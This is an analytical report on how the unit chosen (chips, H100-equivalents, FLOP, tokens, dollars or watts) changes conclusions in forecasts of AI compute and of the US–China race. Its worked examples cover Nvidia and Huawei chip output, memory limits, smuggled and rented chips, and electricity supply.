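# How the choice of unit changes conclusions in AI capability and race forecasts

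## How a unit enters a forecast

An analyst who wants to know whether the United States is ahead of China in artificial intelligence (AI), how fast AI systems are improving, or in what year a company will train a model of a given size has to choose a unit, meaning the thing to count. The unit could be chips, dollars, watts, arithmetic operations, pieces of text, test scores or months. Two analysts can study the same data centers and company accounts and name different leaders because they chose different units. Economists comparing countries with different currencies and military analysts comparing armies with different equipment faced this problem long before AI researchers did.

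Converting one unit to another requires a conversion factor, which is the amount of one unit that corresponds to one of the other. In AI these factors differ a lot between rivals and change every year, so the choice of unit can change a forecast's conclusions. It would not if both rivals had the same factor and it never changed.

### From dollars to finished tasks

The units used in AI forecasting form a chain. A company spends dollars on chips, which perform arithmetic at a certain speed. Over weeks or months, that arithmetic adds up to a trained model, or it is used to run a finished model for users, which is called inference. Inference produces text, and the text may complete a task, such as repairing a program. Every chip also draws electricity.

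Forecasters convert dollars into chips by dividing by the price of a chip. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps public databases on AI hardware, prices the H100, a chip that the American designer Nvidia released in 2022, at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. Analysts often estimate chip counts from revenue. Nvidia rarely publishes exactly how many chips it sells, so Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts from revenue to count the chips sold by Nvidia and its rival AMD. These counts have therefore already been converted from dollars, and any error in the assumed prices carries over into them.

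The amount of computing performance a dollar buys also depends on who spends it. By Epoch AI's figures, a dollar spent in 2025 on the H20, a slower chip Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export rules, bought 0.32 times as much performance as a dollar spent on the H100 at its 2025 price. A dollar Google spent on its own TPU v6e chip bought about 5.8 times as much as the H100 dollar. Part of the eighteenfold gap between the TPU and the H20 is a matter of accounting, because Google pays its suppliers' profit margin, while Nvidia's customers pay Nvidia's, which is higher.

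Forecasters use a chip's speed to convert a number of chips into a number of operations. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on the decimal numbers that computers store in "floating-point" form, and FLOP/s is the number of these that a chip performs each second. The EU's AI Act, in the text that the European Commission publishes, defines a FLOP more widely as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". Some writers use FLOPs for the total and FLOPS for the rate, so it helps to check which one a sentence is about.

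Few people have a feel for 10²¹ operations a second, so analysts restate computing capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, about 2 × 10¹⁵, and multiplies by the number of chips. One million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, make 2.3 million H100e. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology policy newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that the roughly 1.5 million H20s China bought come to only 224,000 H100e. H100e measures theoretical peak speed and leaves out memory, which matters a good deal for inference.

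The "8-bit" in that recipe is also a choice. It is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number, and halving it roughly doubles the speed. The think tank IFP estimated that, with no chip exports or smuggling, the American lead over China in AI computing power produced during 2026 would be from 21-fold to 49-fold, depending on whether the estimate used the 4-bit or the 8-bit speed of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100.

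The total number of operations in a training run is the chips' peak operations per second multiplied by the length of the run and the share of peak speed the chips achieve. If a company runs 100,000 H100s for 90 days at a third of their peak speed, the total is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the same figure Epoch AI gives for the training of xAI's Grok 4. Epoch AI also found that training runs for the most advanced language models have lengthened by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, so a forecaster who tracks only the number of chips will miss part of the growth in training compute.

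For inference, the chain goes to tokens instead. A token is a piece of text, often part of a word, that a language model reads or writes, and its size differs between models. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through the conversion. Each weight (a number set during training) that is active for a token requires one multiplication and one addition, and the model uses further operations to process the text so far. The chip must also fetch the weights from memory, and each step takes roughly as long as the slower of the arithmetic and the fetching.

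Epoch AI estimated how many output tokens all 3.4 million Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce if they ran one openly available Chinese model, Kimi K2.6. It calculated 36 billion tokens a second from paper specifications, and 20 billion after calibrating against 111 real test runs. Both numbers assume that a user sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back. If the user sends 128,000, as happens when a model works through a large body of code, the same chips produce 500 million a second, a fortieth of the calibrated figure.

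Tokens per finished task is the least certain link. Three hundred dollars buys about 5 million output tokens from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, or 25 million from Kimi K2.6. These token counts don't show which purchase finishes more work, because that depends on how many tokens each model needs and how often it succeeds. The number of tokens needed also changes over time. Epoch AI has found that models' answers to standard test questions are getting longer.

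A single AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, and the whole data center draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips. OpenAI reported about 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 at the end of 2025, a little over a ninefold rise. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts the same fleet to H100 equivalents (H100e), which rose seventeenfold, from 103,000 to 1.7 million. Growth looks slower in watts because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt.

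### When the leader changes

Suppose A leads B by a ratio *r* in one unit. Then

A's ratio to B in the new unit = *r* × (A's conversion factor ÷ B's conversion factor).

The leader changes when the quotient in brackets falls below 1/*r*. If A has three times as many chips as B, B leads in operations per second if its chips are more than three times as fast as A's.

In a hypothetical case, country A has 3 million chips that each cost $10,000, draw 500 watts and perform 10¹⁵ operations per second. Country B has 1 million chips that each cost $40,000, draw 1,000 watts and perform 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. A's language model is small and needs 10¹² operations per token, while B's needs 4 × 10¹².

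| Unit | Country A | Country B | A ÷ B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars spent on chips | 30 billion | 40 billion | 0.75 |
| Chips | 3 million | 1 million | 3 |
| Power drawn by the chips | 1.5 gigawatts | 1 gigawatt | 1.5 |
| FLOP/s | 3 × 10²¹ | 5 × 10²¹ | 0.6 |
| Tokens per second | 3 billion | 1.25 billion | 2.4 |

B leads in dollars and in operations, and A leads in every other unit, although each country's holdings are the same in every row. The lead changes more than once along the chain. From chips to FLOP/s, the quotient is 1/5, which is below the 1/3 threshold for a reversal, so the lead passes to B. From FLOP/s to tokens, the quotient is 4, and the lead returns to A.

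The condition also gives a rough idea of which leads in dollars would remain leads in operations. The widest gap in Epoch AI's price table is eighteenfold, between the H20 and the TPU v6e. A 30 to 1 lead in dollars could therefore hardly reverse when converted to operations, but a 2 to 1 lead means little until someone has checked which chips each side is buying.

### When the date moves

To forecast that AI will reach X by year Y, a forecaster picks a quantity that grows, sets a threshold for it, and calculates when it will cross that threshold. If the quantity multiplies by *g* every year, it takes ln *k* ÷ ln *g* years to grow *k*-fold (ln is the natural logarithm). If two forecasters' conversion factors differ by a factor of *k*, their dates for the same crossing will therefore differ by that many years.

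A tenfold difference moves the date by 1.5 years if the quantity grows 4.5-fold a year, and by 3.3 years if it only doubles each year. The 4.5 figure is the middle of the 4-to-5-fold range that Epoch AI reports for the first and largest stage of training. The other growth rates below come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, as of November 2026.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Shift from a tenfold difference |
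|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models | 5× | 1.4 years |
| Cost of training them | 3.5× | 1.8 years |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5× | 2.5 years |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 5.8 years |

Errors in converting between units shift a forecast less when growth is fast. A forecaster who is wrong by a factor of ten about how much computation an ability requires can miss the date by only a year and a half if the trend holds, but by several years if growth slows.

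If the conversion factor between two units changes over time, the choice of unit changes the growth rate. Training compute has grown by a factor of 5 a year and training cost by a factor of 3.5, which is about the difference one would expect if each dollar buys some 49% more performance every year. Someone who tracked only spending and assumed that a dollar always buys the same amount of compute would expect a hundredfold increase in compute to take 3.7 years, but at the growth rate for compute it takes 2.9.

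### Unit, scope and error

Estimates can also differ because of scope, meaning what a count includes, and a change of scope can change the leader even when the unit stays fixed. Epoch AI estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI used 1.74 million H100e and Google DeepMind used 1.58 million. But OpenAI rents nearly all of its hardware, while Google owns a very large fleet, so Google is far ahead if the count covers owned hardware instead. ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million H100e for China includes about a million in data centers abroad, which Chinese companies use remotely. Similarly, a training compute figure for one final run leaves out the experiments that came before it, and in 2024 most of OpenAI's research computing went to experiments.

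The remaining source of disagreement is error. Analysts agree on unit and scope, but somebody has the number wrong, and no conversion factor can fix that. Willison (2025) records that in early 2025 the writer Ethan Mollick described Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a model in the 10²⁶ FLOP class, and Anthropic wrote to correct him. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that outsiders generally overestimate the company's training compute and that most Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

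Wide error ranges can also make a ranking uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval is 1.25 to 2.19 million H100e for OpenAI and 1.01 to 2.55 million for DeepMind, so it is close to a coin toss whether OpenAI, whose estimate is a tenth higher, has more compute. ChinaTalk's interval for China is 1.8 to 4.8 million H100e. ChinaTalk raised its median for chips smuggled in during 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e because of a single news story about a plot to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China.

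### Stocks and flows, inputs and outputs

A stock is how much exists on a given day, and a flow is how much arrives in a given period. According to Epoch AI's figures, the world's total stock of AI computing power has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, while the flow of new chips has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Both can be true because the flow surged about sixfold in 2023, and a stock that starts small keeps growing faster than its inflow for some time after such a surge. If the flow kept growing 2.5 times a year, the stock's growth would slow toward the same rate. A forecast of growth in "AI compute" could use either rate, and over three years the results would differ by more than a factor of two.

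Dollars, chips, watts and operations are inputs. Test scores and finished tasks are outputs, and tokens don't fit clearly in either group. Better algorithms produce more output from the same input, so a rival's inputs are an unreliable guide to its abilities. Epoch AI argues that even FLOP differ in value, because training a model to reason step by step has yielded far more per operation than the earlier stage of learning to predict text. Adding the two into one total hides this difference.

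When rivals use different currencies, amounts of money must also be converted into a common one. Purchasing power parity (PPP) is an exchange rate at which a given basket of goods and services costs the same in both countries. It differs from the market exchange rate because many things, such as haircuts and soldiers' labor, cost less in poorer countries. The World Bank's *International Comparison Program*, which collects the prices, warns against reading much into close rankings. The result also depends on which country's prices are used to value the basket. This is known as the index number problem.

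For each case from here on, the question is whether the choice of unit reversed the conclusion, exaggerated or shrank it, or made no difference. The choice exaggerated or shrank OpenAI's growth, measured in watts or H100e, and IFP's 21-fold or 49-fold American lead. It made no difference to ChinaTalk's estimates. A day after the first, Nick Corvino published a second ChinaTalk article that ignored chip shipments and added up the workloads that China's AI companies have to run. Corvino called this method less precise and more reliant on guesswork, and arrived at 2.8 million H100e.

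## Chips counted one by one, and the computing power they add up to

Epoch AI estimates, in a report on Huawei's chip plans, that Nvidia will make about 5.9 million AI chips in 2026. It expects Huawei, which designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend line, to make about 1.5 million, which puts Nvidia ahead by roughly 4 to 1. In H100 equivalents (H100e), the same production comes to 23 million against 880,000, or 26 to 1.

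The gap widens because the average Nvidia chip of 2026 is worth 3.9 H100e and the average Ascend only 0.59. Huawei's two new chips, the Ascend 950PR and 950DT, each do about half as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.07 million of them. Another 430,000 will be the older Ascend 910C, worth about 0.8 H100e apiece. Together they come to 0.54 million plus 0.34 million, or 0.88 million H100e. The new chips are slower than the 910C because Huawei shrank the processor, probably so that its Chinese manufacturer would spoil a smaller share of them.

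Nvidia leads Huawei in both chips and computing power, but whether Huawei appears to be catching up depends on the unit. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, makes deliberately generous assumptions about Huawei's output: 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, against 4.5, 6.75 and 10.1 million for Nvidia. Counted in chips, Huawei's output rises from 18% of Nvidia's to 30% and then 40%, so Huawei appears to be catching up fast. Measured in computing power, it falls from 5% to 4% and then 2% in McGuire's projections, because Nvidia's best chip goes from five times as fast as Huawei's best to seventeen times as fast over the same period.

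McGuire's forecast has held up so far. Epoch AI's later estimate for 2025 is 800,000 Ascends, the number McGuire considered generous, and its estimate of 1.5 million for 2026 is between McGuire's median and generous cases. Huawei's computing power in 2026, a little under 4% of Nvidia's, is also about what McGuire forecast.

The American side also includes chips from companies other than Nvidia. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Their combined computing power was 2 million H100e, more than twice what Huawei will make all year. Broadcom's shipments grew about 65% from the previous quarter when counted in chips and doubled when counted in H100e.

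Some analysts use a newer chip as the unit. Feith, of the Hudson Institute, quotes an IFP estimate for 2026 in equivalents of the B300, Nvidia's leading chip before its new Rubin generation. The estimate is 6.89 million for the United States and 62,000 to 160,000 for Huawei, a ratio of between 43 and 111 to 1. Changing the unit divides both sides by the same number, so it can't widen the ratio unless it also changes the precision of the arithmetic. The IFP ratio is wider partly because it covers every American designer, and it also seems to assume fewer Ascends.

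### What peak speed leaves out

H100e doesn't account for memory, but a chip reaches its peak speed only when data arrives fast enough. Most of that data comes from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), fast memory beside the processor. The amount of data HBM delivers per second is the chip's memory bandwidth.

Huawei's two new chips show how much memory speed can matter. The 950PR and the 950DT contain the same processor, so each counts as half an H100e, but the 950DT's memory delivers 4 terabytes a second and the 950PR's only 1.6. A language model runs in two stages. In prefill, the chip reads the user's text, which takes a lot of arithmetic per byte of data. In decode, it writes the answer token by token and has to fetch the model's weights from memory for each token. A 950PR may therefore run decode at well under half the speed of a 950DT. Huawei sells the 950PR for prefill, and Epoch AI thinks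 it chose cheaper, slower memory for that chip because it could not get enough HBM.

H100e understates the value of Huawei's chips for work that depends on memory bandwidth. At 4-bit precision, Nvidia's B300 is 6.75 times as fast as Huawei's 950DT, but it probably costs twice as much, about $40,000 against $20,000, so it is about 3.4 times as fast per dollar. (Huawei has published no price, so the $20,000 is Epoch AI's guess.) The B300 has only twice the bandwidth, 8 terabytes a second against 4, so at those prices the two chips provide the same bandwidth per dollar.

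The performance gap between American chips also depends on the job. IFP estimated that Blackwell chips are 1.5 times as good as the older H200 in training, while their advantage in inference ranges from almost nothing to fivefold, depending on the workload. A single H100e figure therefore can't be right for all of these jobs.

Software has the opposite effect. On paper a 910C is worth about 0.8 of an H100, but McGuire reports that researchers at DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer, found it performed only 60% as well. If they are right, H100e overstates the 910C by about a third. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis test in which one Nvidia system produced 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one serving program and 9,228 with another, while serving each user at the same speed. If changing the program can raise output nearly fivefold on identical hardware, Huawei's newer software tools could greatly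 reduce its chips' output. DeepSeek also tried to train a model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but it failed to complete a run and went back to Nvidia.

Epoch AI judges that Huawei's real performance is, for now, probably below its H100e figure. That seems right for training. It is less obvious for decode, because bandwidth and software have opposite effects and nobody outside the companies has published enough test results to show which effect is larger. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an Inference Performance Index, which compares chips by memory and chip-to-chip links as well as by speed.

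### A shrinking gap in memory and a stubborn one in computing power

Memory also limits how many chips Huawei can make. Before American export controls on HBM took effect at the turn of 2025, Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million stacks of it, mostly from Samsung, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. It therefore also estimates what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone, from the memory makers CXMT and XMC. The calculation splits the gap into two parts:

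gap in computing power = gap in usable memory × gap in computing power per gigabyte.

Usable memory here means high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that ends up in a working chip. Every number in the table is Nvidia's figure divided by Huawei's.

| Nvidia ÷ Huawei | 2026 | 2028 | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable memory | 73 | 11 | 6.6 times narrower |
| Computing power per gigabyte | 2.7 | 9.1 | 3.4 times wider |
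| Computing power (product of the two) | 197 | 100 | 2 times narrower |
| Memory bandwidth | 71 | 32 | 2.2 times narrower |

CXMT is shifting capacity to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), from 5,000 silicon wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028, so a forecaster who tracks memory sees China's gap shrink more than sixfold in two years. In computing power, about half of the gap remains, because over the same two years Nvidia moves to Rubin Ultra, a chip that does far more arithmetic per gigabyte of memory.

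The production figures in the same report support this. Epoch AI expects Huawei to build 240,000 of its 2026 chips with Chinese HBM. At half an H100e each, they add up to about 120,000 H100e. Nvidia's 23 million is about 190 times that, close to the 197 in the table. For 2028, Epoch AI has Huawei at just under 1 million H100e and Nvidia at nearly 100 million, which again is about 100 to 1. The ratio roughly halves between 2026 and 2028, but the absolute gap grows from about 23 million H100e a year to nearly 100 million.

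If only chips with Chinese HBM are counted, Huawei's output of computing power doubles relative to Nvidia's, from about 0.5% in 2026 to 1% in 2028. Counting every chip Huawei builds raises the 2026 figure to nearly 4%, so comparing that with the 1% for 2028 exaggerates Huawei's decline. Some of the fall is real, because the stockpile runs out, but Huawei can presumably keep smuggling some HBM and building some chips with ordinary memory. Epoch AI modeled an extreme case in which Huawei smuggles ten times its domestic HBM supply in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, and makes 11 million H100e, or 11% of Nvidia's output.

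The 2028 figures also depend heavily on a chip that nobody has built yet. Epoch AI assumes that a Rubin Ultra will carry 256 gigabytes of memory. Early reports said a terabyte, and more recent ones have gone as low as 192 gigabytes because HBM is scarce. Because memory is the scarce input in the model, Nvidia could build only about a quarter as many chips if each carried a terabyte, and the gap in computing power would drop from a factor of 100 to about 25. That is still a very large lead, and Epoch AI's own error range for the gap stays above 20.

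### A slower chip in a faster system

Huawei connects more chips to make up for each one being slower. In April 2025 it had the CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 Ascend 910Cs so tightly that software can treat them almost as one machine. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) compared it with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, an article for the semiconductor newsletter SemiAnalysis.

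| | CloudMatrix 384 ÷ GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|
| Speed per chip | about 1/3 |
| Number of chips | 5.3 |
| Speed of the whole system (16-bit) | 1.6 to 1.8 |
| Memory capacity | 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.1 |
| Power drawn | 4.1 |
| Speed per watt | 0.4 |

Each Nvidia chip is three times as fast as Huawei's, but Huawei's system has more than five times as many chips, so Huawei leads per system, with 300 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. Patel and colleagues call that almost double Nvidia's figure, though the ratio seems nearer 1.6 based on their own power figures. Nvidia leads again per watt. Patel and colleagues don't think the electricity matters much in China, which has added as much generating capacity since 2011 as the entire American grid has.

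The advantage is real for some work. Nvidia's chips exchange data at 900 gigabytes a second within a rack but only about 100 between racks, so a job that needs several hundred chips in constant contact may run better on Huawei's larger system. Epoch AI calls large systems the area where Huawei is arguably most competitive. Still, each chip in the CloudMatrix has less than half the link speed of a Blackwell in its rack. A system is also an arbitrary unit, since Huawei's covers 16 racks, and a customer who fills 16 racks with Nvidia's equipment gets roughly ten times the computing power of Huawei's system, if the building can supply the electricity.

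Comparing whole systems also leaves out the parts that go into each one. The CloudMatrix uses 3.6 times the memory to get about 1.7 times the speed, so it does less than half as much arithmetic per gigabyte, and Huawei is short of this high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Most of the 910C processors came from TSMC in Taiwan, through an intermediary that got around American sanctions, and the memory came largely from Samsung in South Korea. Patel and colleagues count enough of both for between 1 million and 1.6 million 910Cs, and even the larger number would fill only about 4,000 systems.

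The number of systems matters more than the speed of each one. On generous assumptions, McGuire expected Huawei to make fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems by 2027, plus about 600 of its successor, the SuperPoD, which links 8,192 Ascend 950s. Nvidia would make almost 300,000 racks in the same period. By peak speed, a CloudMatrix is worth about 1.7 of Nvidia's 2025 racks and a SuperPoD about 23, so all of Huawei's systems would equal about 22,000 of those racks. Nvidia would have more than thirteen times as many, and its later racks are much faster. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the largest American one.

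Customers' choices support the same conclusion. In *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman found that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek all still relied mainly on Nvidia chips, even though Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had been saying that China was right behind.

### Smuggled chips and rented chips

Huawei's production is a poor guide to how much computing power China has because Chinese developers rely on Nvidia. ChinaTalk estimates China's total stock at 2.8 million H100e, more than three times what Huawei will make in 2026. Much of the rest is Nvidia hardware that Chinese companies smuggled, rented abroad or bought while they could.

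Smuggled chips are the hardest part to count. Epoch AI's estimates range from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 equivalents (H100e), or from a third of Huawei's output for 2026 to nearly twice that.

An estimate in dollars can't be turned into a useful figure for computing power without knowing which chips were sold and at what markup. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary on the ChinaTechNews site, puts the banned Nvidia chips in Chinese hands at $10 billion. That would buy 385,000 H100s at their 2025 price, or 250,000 B300s, which are several times as fast, at about $40,000 each. Smugglers' customers also pay more than the list price. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reported that a rack of B300s was selling for $2.8 million on the black market.

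Rented chips make it less clear what a chip count should cover. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Chinese companies have been able to legally rent Nvidia chips in other countries' data centers, and that an American agency began mapping how they do it in August 2026. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, prompted the review by drawing attention to the practice. In November, Nvidia required the cloud companies it supplies to keep 51% of their business non-Chinese, and the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access.

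If the foreign rentals in ChinaTalk's total ended, China's stock would fall from 2.8 million to 1.8 million H100e and the American lead would grow from 9:1 to 14:1, even though no chips had moved. The rented million should be included in an estimate of what Chinese companies can train this year, but probably not in an estimate of what they could still use in a crisis.

Published ratios of American to Chinese total computing stocks agree fairly well. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* put the American lead at 10 to 1 in total operations. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* of November 2026, put it at about 7 to 1. IFP's December 2026 report gives about 8 to 1 for the two countries as a whole and 10 to 1 for their leading developers. These ratios are far below the 26 to 1 ratio in production because both countries' stocks include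 Nvidia chips.

### Whether compute is the real American lead

Wang's article gives the American lead in two units, as roughly seven times the compute and as six to nine months in models. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organization Forethought, Parrack (2026) considers which matters more. Parrack uses "pacing" to mean that American companies would run their research below full speed for safety while continuing to deploy AI. This would use up some of the months. Parrack argues that the United States can accept that loss because its real advantage is a 9-to-1 lead in compute, which slower research would not reduce.

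The argument starts from the claim that more compute speeds up research. As AI systems do more of the work of AI research, a company with more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once. But research is hard to do in parallel, so its speed rises more slowly than compute. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this may make its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable.

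Those two numbers fit a square-root rule, since √3.5 is about 1.87. Under such a rule, a laboratory has to quadruple its compute to double its speed. But nobody has measured the exponent well, and it may change as AI takes over more of the research. If speed grew with the 0.3 power of compute, the same 3.5-fold edge would yield 1.5 times the speed, and with the 0.7 power it would yield 2.4 times.

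Parrack's policy conclusion does not depend heavily on the exponent. Whatever the exponent, the American laboratory needs the same amount of research compute as its Chinese rival to go as fast, which is 29% of what it has. It could use the other 71% for safety, security or customers. If it used 57% for research, twice as much as its rival uses, it would go 1.4 times as fast under the square-root rule. These figures hold only if both companies have equally good models, but a company that has fallen behind would have worse AI researchers running on its chips.

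The second step concerns deployment. With models of equal quality, nine times the compute could run about nine times as many AI workers, in the economy or in the military. Parrack calls nine a minimum and offers seventeen as a possible figure. Suppose China has 1 unit of compute and the United States has 9. If China spends half of its unit on research, it has 0.5 left for deployment. The United States matches that research with 0.5 and has 8.5 left, which is 17 times as much. The ratio is that high only if a single American program does the matching. If four competing companies each spend 0.5, the United States has 7 left and the ratio is 14.

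The strongest of the three objections Parrack considers is that China could pool its compute while the United States can't. A national ratio is a poor guide to a contest between one pooled program and one company. Half of ChinaTalk's total for China is 1.4 million H100e, so matching a Chinese program of that size in December 2025 would have taken about four-fifths of OpenAI's 1.74 million, far more than the small fraction Parrack suggests. Under the square-root rule, a program that used all 2.8 million would do research about 1.3 times as fast as OpenAI could with its whole fleet, so comparing a pooled program with a company instead of country with country reverses the lead.

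A pool that large isn't likely, because it would leave China's companies with nothing to serve their customers, and Beijing can hardly commandeer a million rented chips in other countries. Half of the remaining 1.8 million is 0.9 million, which would leave OpenAI with a speed advantage of about 1.4. American fleets have also grown since December 2025. But *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, had already made the general point that China doesn't need parity, only enough chips for one leading training run. That was about 100,000 chips when CSIS made the comparison, and China had them. CSIS expects this to get harder for China, because one leading run may take millions of chips by 2030.

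Parrack also objects that export controls could fail while the United States is slowing down. McGuire calculated that selling China 3 million H200s in a single year would give it more computing power than it could make itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so such a sale would roughly double ChinaTalk's total for China and cut a 9-to-1 lead to about 4 to 1. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, treats the future of the controls as uncertain, with outcomes ranging from a bargain with China to strict enforcement. A change of policy could therefore remove half of a lead in compute within a year or two, which makes the lead less secure than Parrack's comparison with months suggests.

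One clear advantage of a lead in computing power over a lead in models is that a spy can't copy it. Parrack points out that China could erase much of the American lead in models overnight by stealing their weights or copying the methods behind them. It would then have to run the models on its own chips.

Parrack also asks what happens if the United States misjudges the slowdown and China's models pull ahead. The case for deployment helps only partly here. Nine times as many workers may well make up for slightly worse ones, but it is hard to say how much worse they could be before the larger number stopped being enough. The ninefold advantage is also a ratio of H100e, and much of the work of running AI workers is decode, where bandwidth matters more than peak speed. For chips with Chinese HBM in 2026, Huawei's deficit in bandwidth was only about a third as large as its deficit in peak speed.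 If China's whole stock also has a smaller deficit in bandwidth than in peak speed, the American advantage in AI workers is smaller than 9 to 1.

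## Electricity as a measure of AI capacity

China trails the United States in chips and computing power but is far ahead in electricity. Tian and Wen (2026) report in *China's electricity advantage in the AI race* that China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours (kWh) in 2025, about a third of the world's output and 2.4 times as much as the United States. China is also adding generating capacity faster. In 2025 it added more than three times France's total, and its plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for another 1,500 gigawatts (GW), more than the European Union has installed.

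OpenAI has warned Washington that the United States cannot keep its advantage in AI if this "electron gap" persists. Elon Musk, whose xAI builds some of the largest American data centers, expects China to end up with far more computing power than anyone else, partly because its electricity supply is larger and growing faster. Both want more American power plants for their own data centers, but China does generate more electricity than the United States.

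A narrower count covers only the electricity that data centers use. According to Li (2026), in *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, China's computing centers used about 170 billion kWh in 2025, and American data centers used about 192 billion in 2024. Li quotes 2030 projections of 800 billion kWh for China and 649 billion for the United States, which would put China ahead within a few years. But these add up to about 1,450 billion kWh, while the International Energy Agency (IEA) expects only about 950 billion for the whole world in 2030, according to Pochelyntsev (2026) in *The Race to Power AI*. If the IEA is right, at least one of the national projections is much too high. These counts also include ordinary servers that run websites and company databases, which is probably why the two countries look so close.

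### Electricity without chips

Electricity only limits a country that has chips to plug in:

computing power = the smaller of (chips × speed per chip) and (available power × computing power per watt).

China plans to add far more generating capacity each year than Huawei's new chips need. Each chip at Huawei's Horinger data center, described below, needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling. At that rate, the 1.5 million chips that Huawei will make in 2026 need between 3 and 4 GW. China plans to add an average of 300 GW of generating capacity a year. Even if the new plants, many of them solar and wind farms, deliver only a fifth of their rated capacity on average, a year's additions could power more than fifteen times Huawei's 2026 output.

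China could also power as much AI computing capacity as the United States has. ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million H100e for China and a 9-to-1 American lead imply about 25 million H100e for the United States. Running that much on Huawei's chips, at Horinger's efficiency, would take about 74 GW including cooling. That is about 6% of the electricity China generates now and 5% of the capacity it plans to add by 2030. But at its 2026 production rate, Huawei would need 28 years to make the chips.

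Chinese AI companies already have larger data centers than they can fill with chips. The developer Z.ai has finished a 1 GW data center that uses only Chinese chips and has switched on part of it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*. At Horinger's power per chip, the full site would hold roughly half a million chips, and Huawei shipped about 812,000 in all of 2025. Tom's Hardware concludes that China can build a data center of that size much faster than it can make the chips for it. Similarly, DeepSeek is building a gigawatt-scale site in Inner Mongolia but plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips there, which would use less than a third of a gigawatt. TechNode (2026) reports that even this schedule depends on how many chips Huawei can produce.

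Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The United States has about 7 times China's AI computing power, but China generates 2.4 times as much electricity, so the United States has 17 times as much AI computing power per kWh generated. More efficient chips account for about a factor of two. The remaining factor of eight or nine arises because the United States uses a much larger share of its electricity for AI chips. A country's total generation is therefore a poor measure of its AI capacity.

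Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, avoid this conversion problem by rating each layer of the industry separately. They judge that China leads in energy, while the G7 countries and their partners dominate semiconductors and cloud infrastructure.

### What a megawatt covers

Comparing sites by power is hard because a figure in megawatts (MW) can refer to three quantities. The narrowest is the rated power of the chips. IT power adds the rest of the servers and the network between them, and facility power adds cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI usually multiplies the chips' rated power by about 1.74 to get IT power. It then multiplies IT power by 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, or 1.4 for others, to get peak facility power. The 99 data centers Epoch AI tracks have 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power.

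These figures are all capacities. Actual consumption averages 60% to 80% of capacity, so multiplying megawatts by the hours in a year overstates the kilowatt-hours consumed.

Horinger's figure is IT power. OpenAI has never said what its 1.9 GW covers, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives a 90% chance that it is also IT power. This is partly because the industry usually quotes IT power and partly because the alternative would imply that OpenAI has surprisingly few chips.

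### Horinger in three units

Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated its size from satellite images. They counted and measured the rooftop cooling units, calculated how much heat these could remove, and inferred the IT power from that. They left out one group of buildings that had too few cooling towers for AI servers. They then used Huawei's sales figures to judge which chips the data center held, and arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs.

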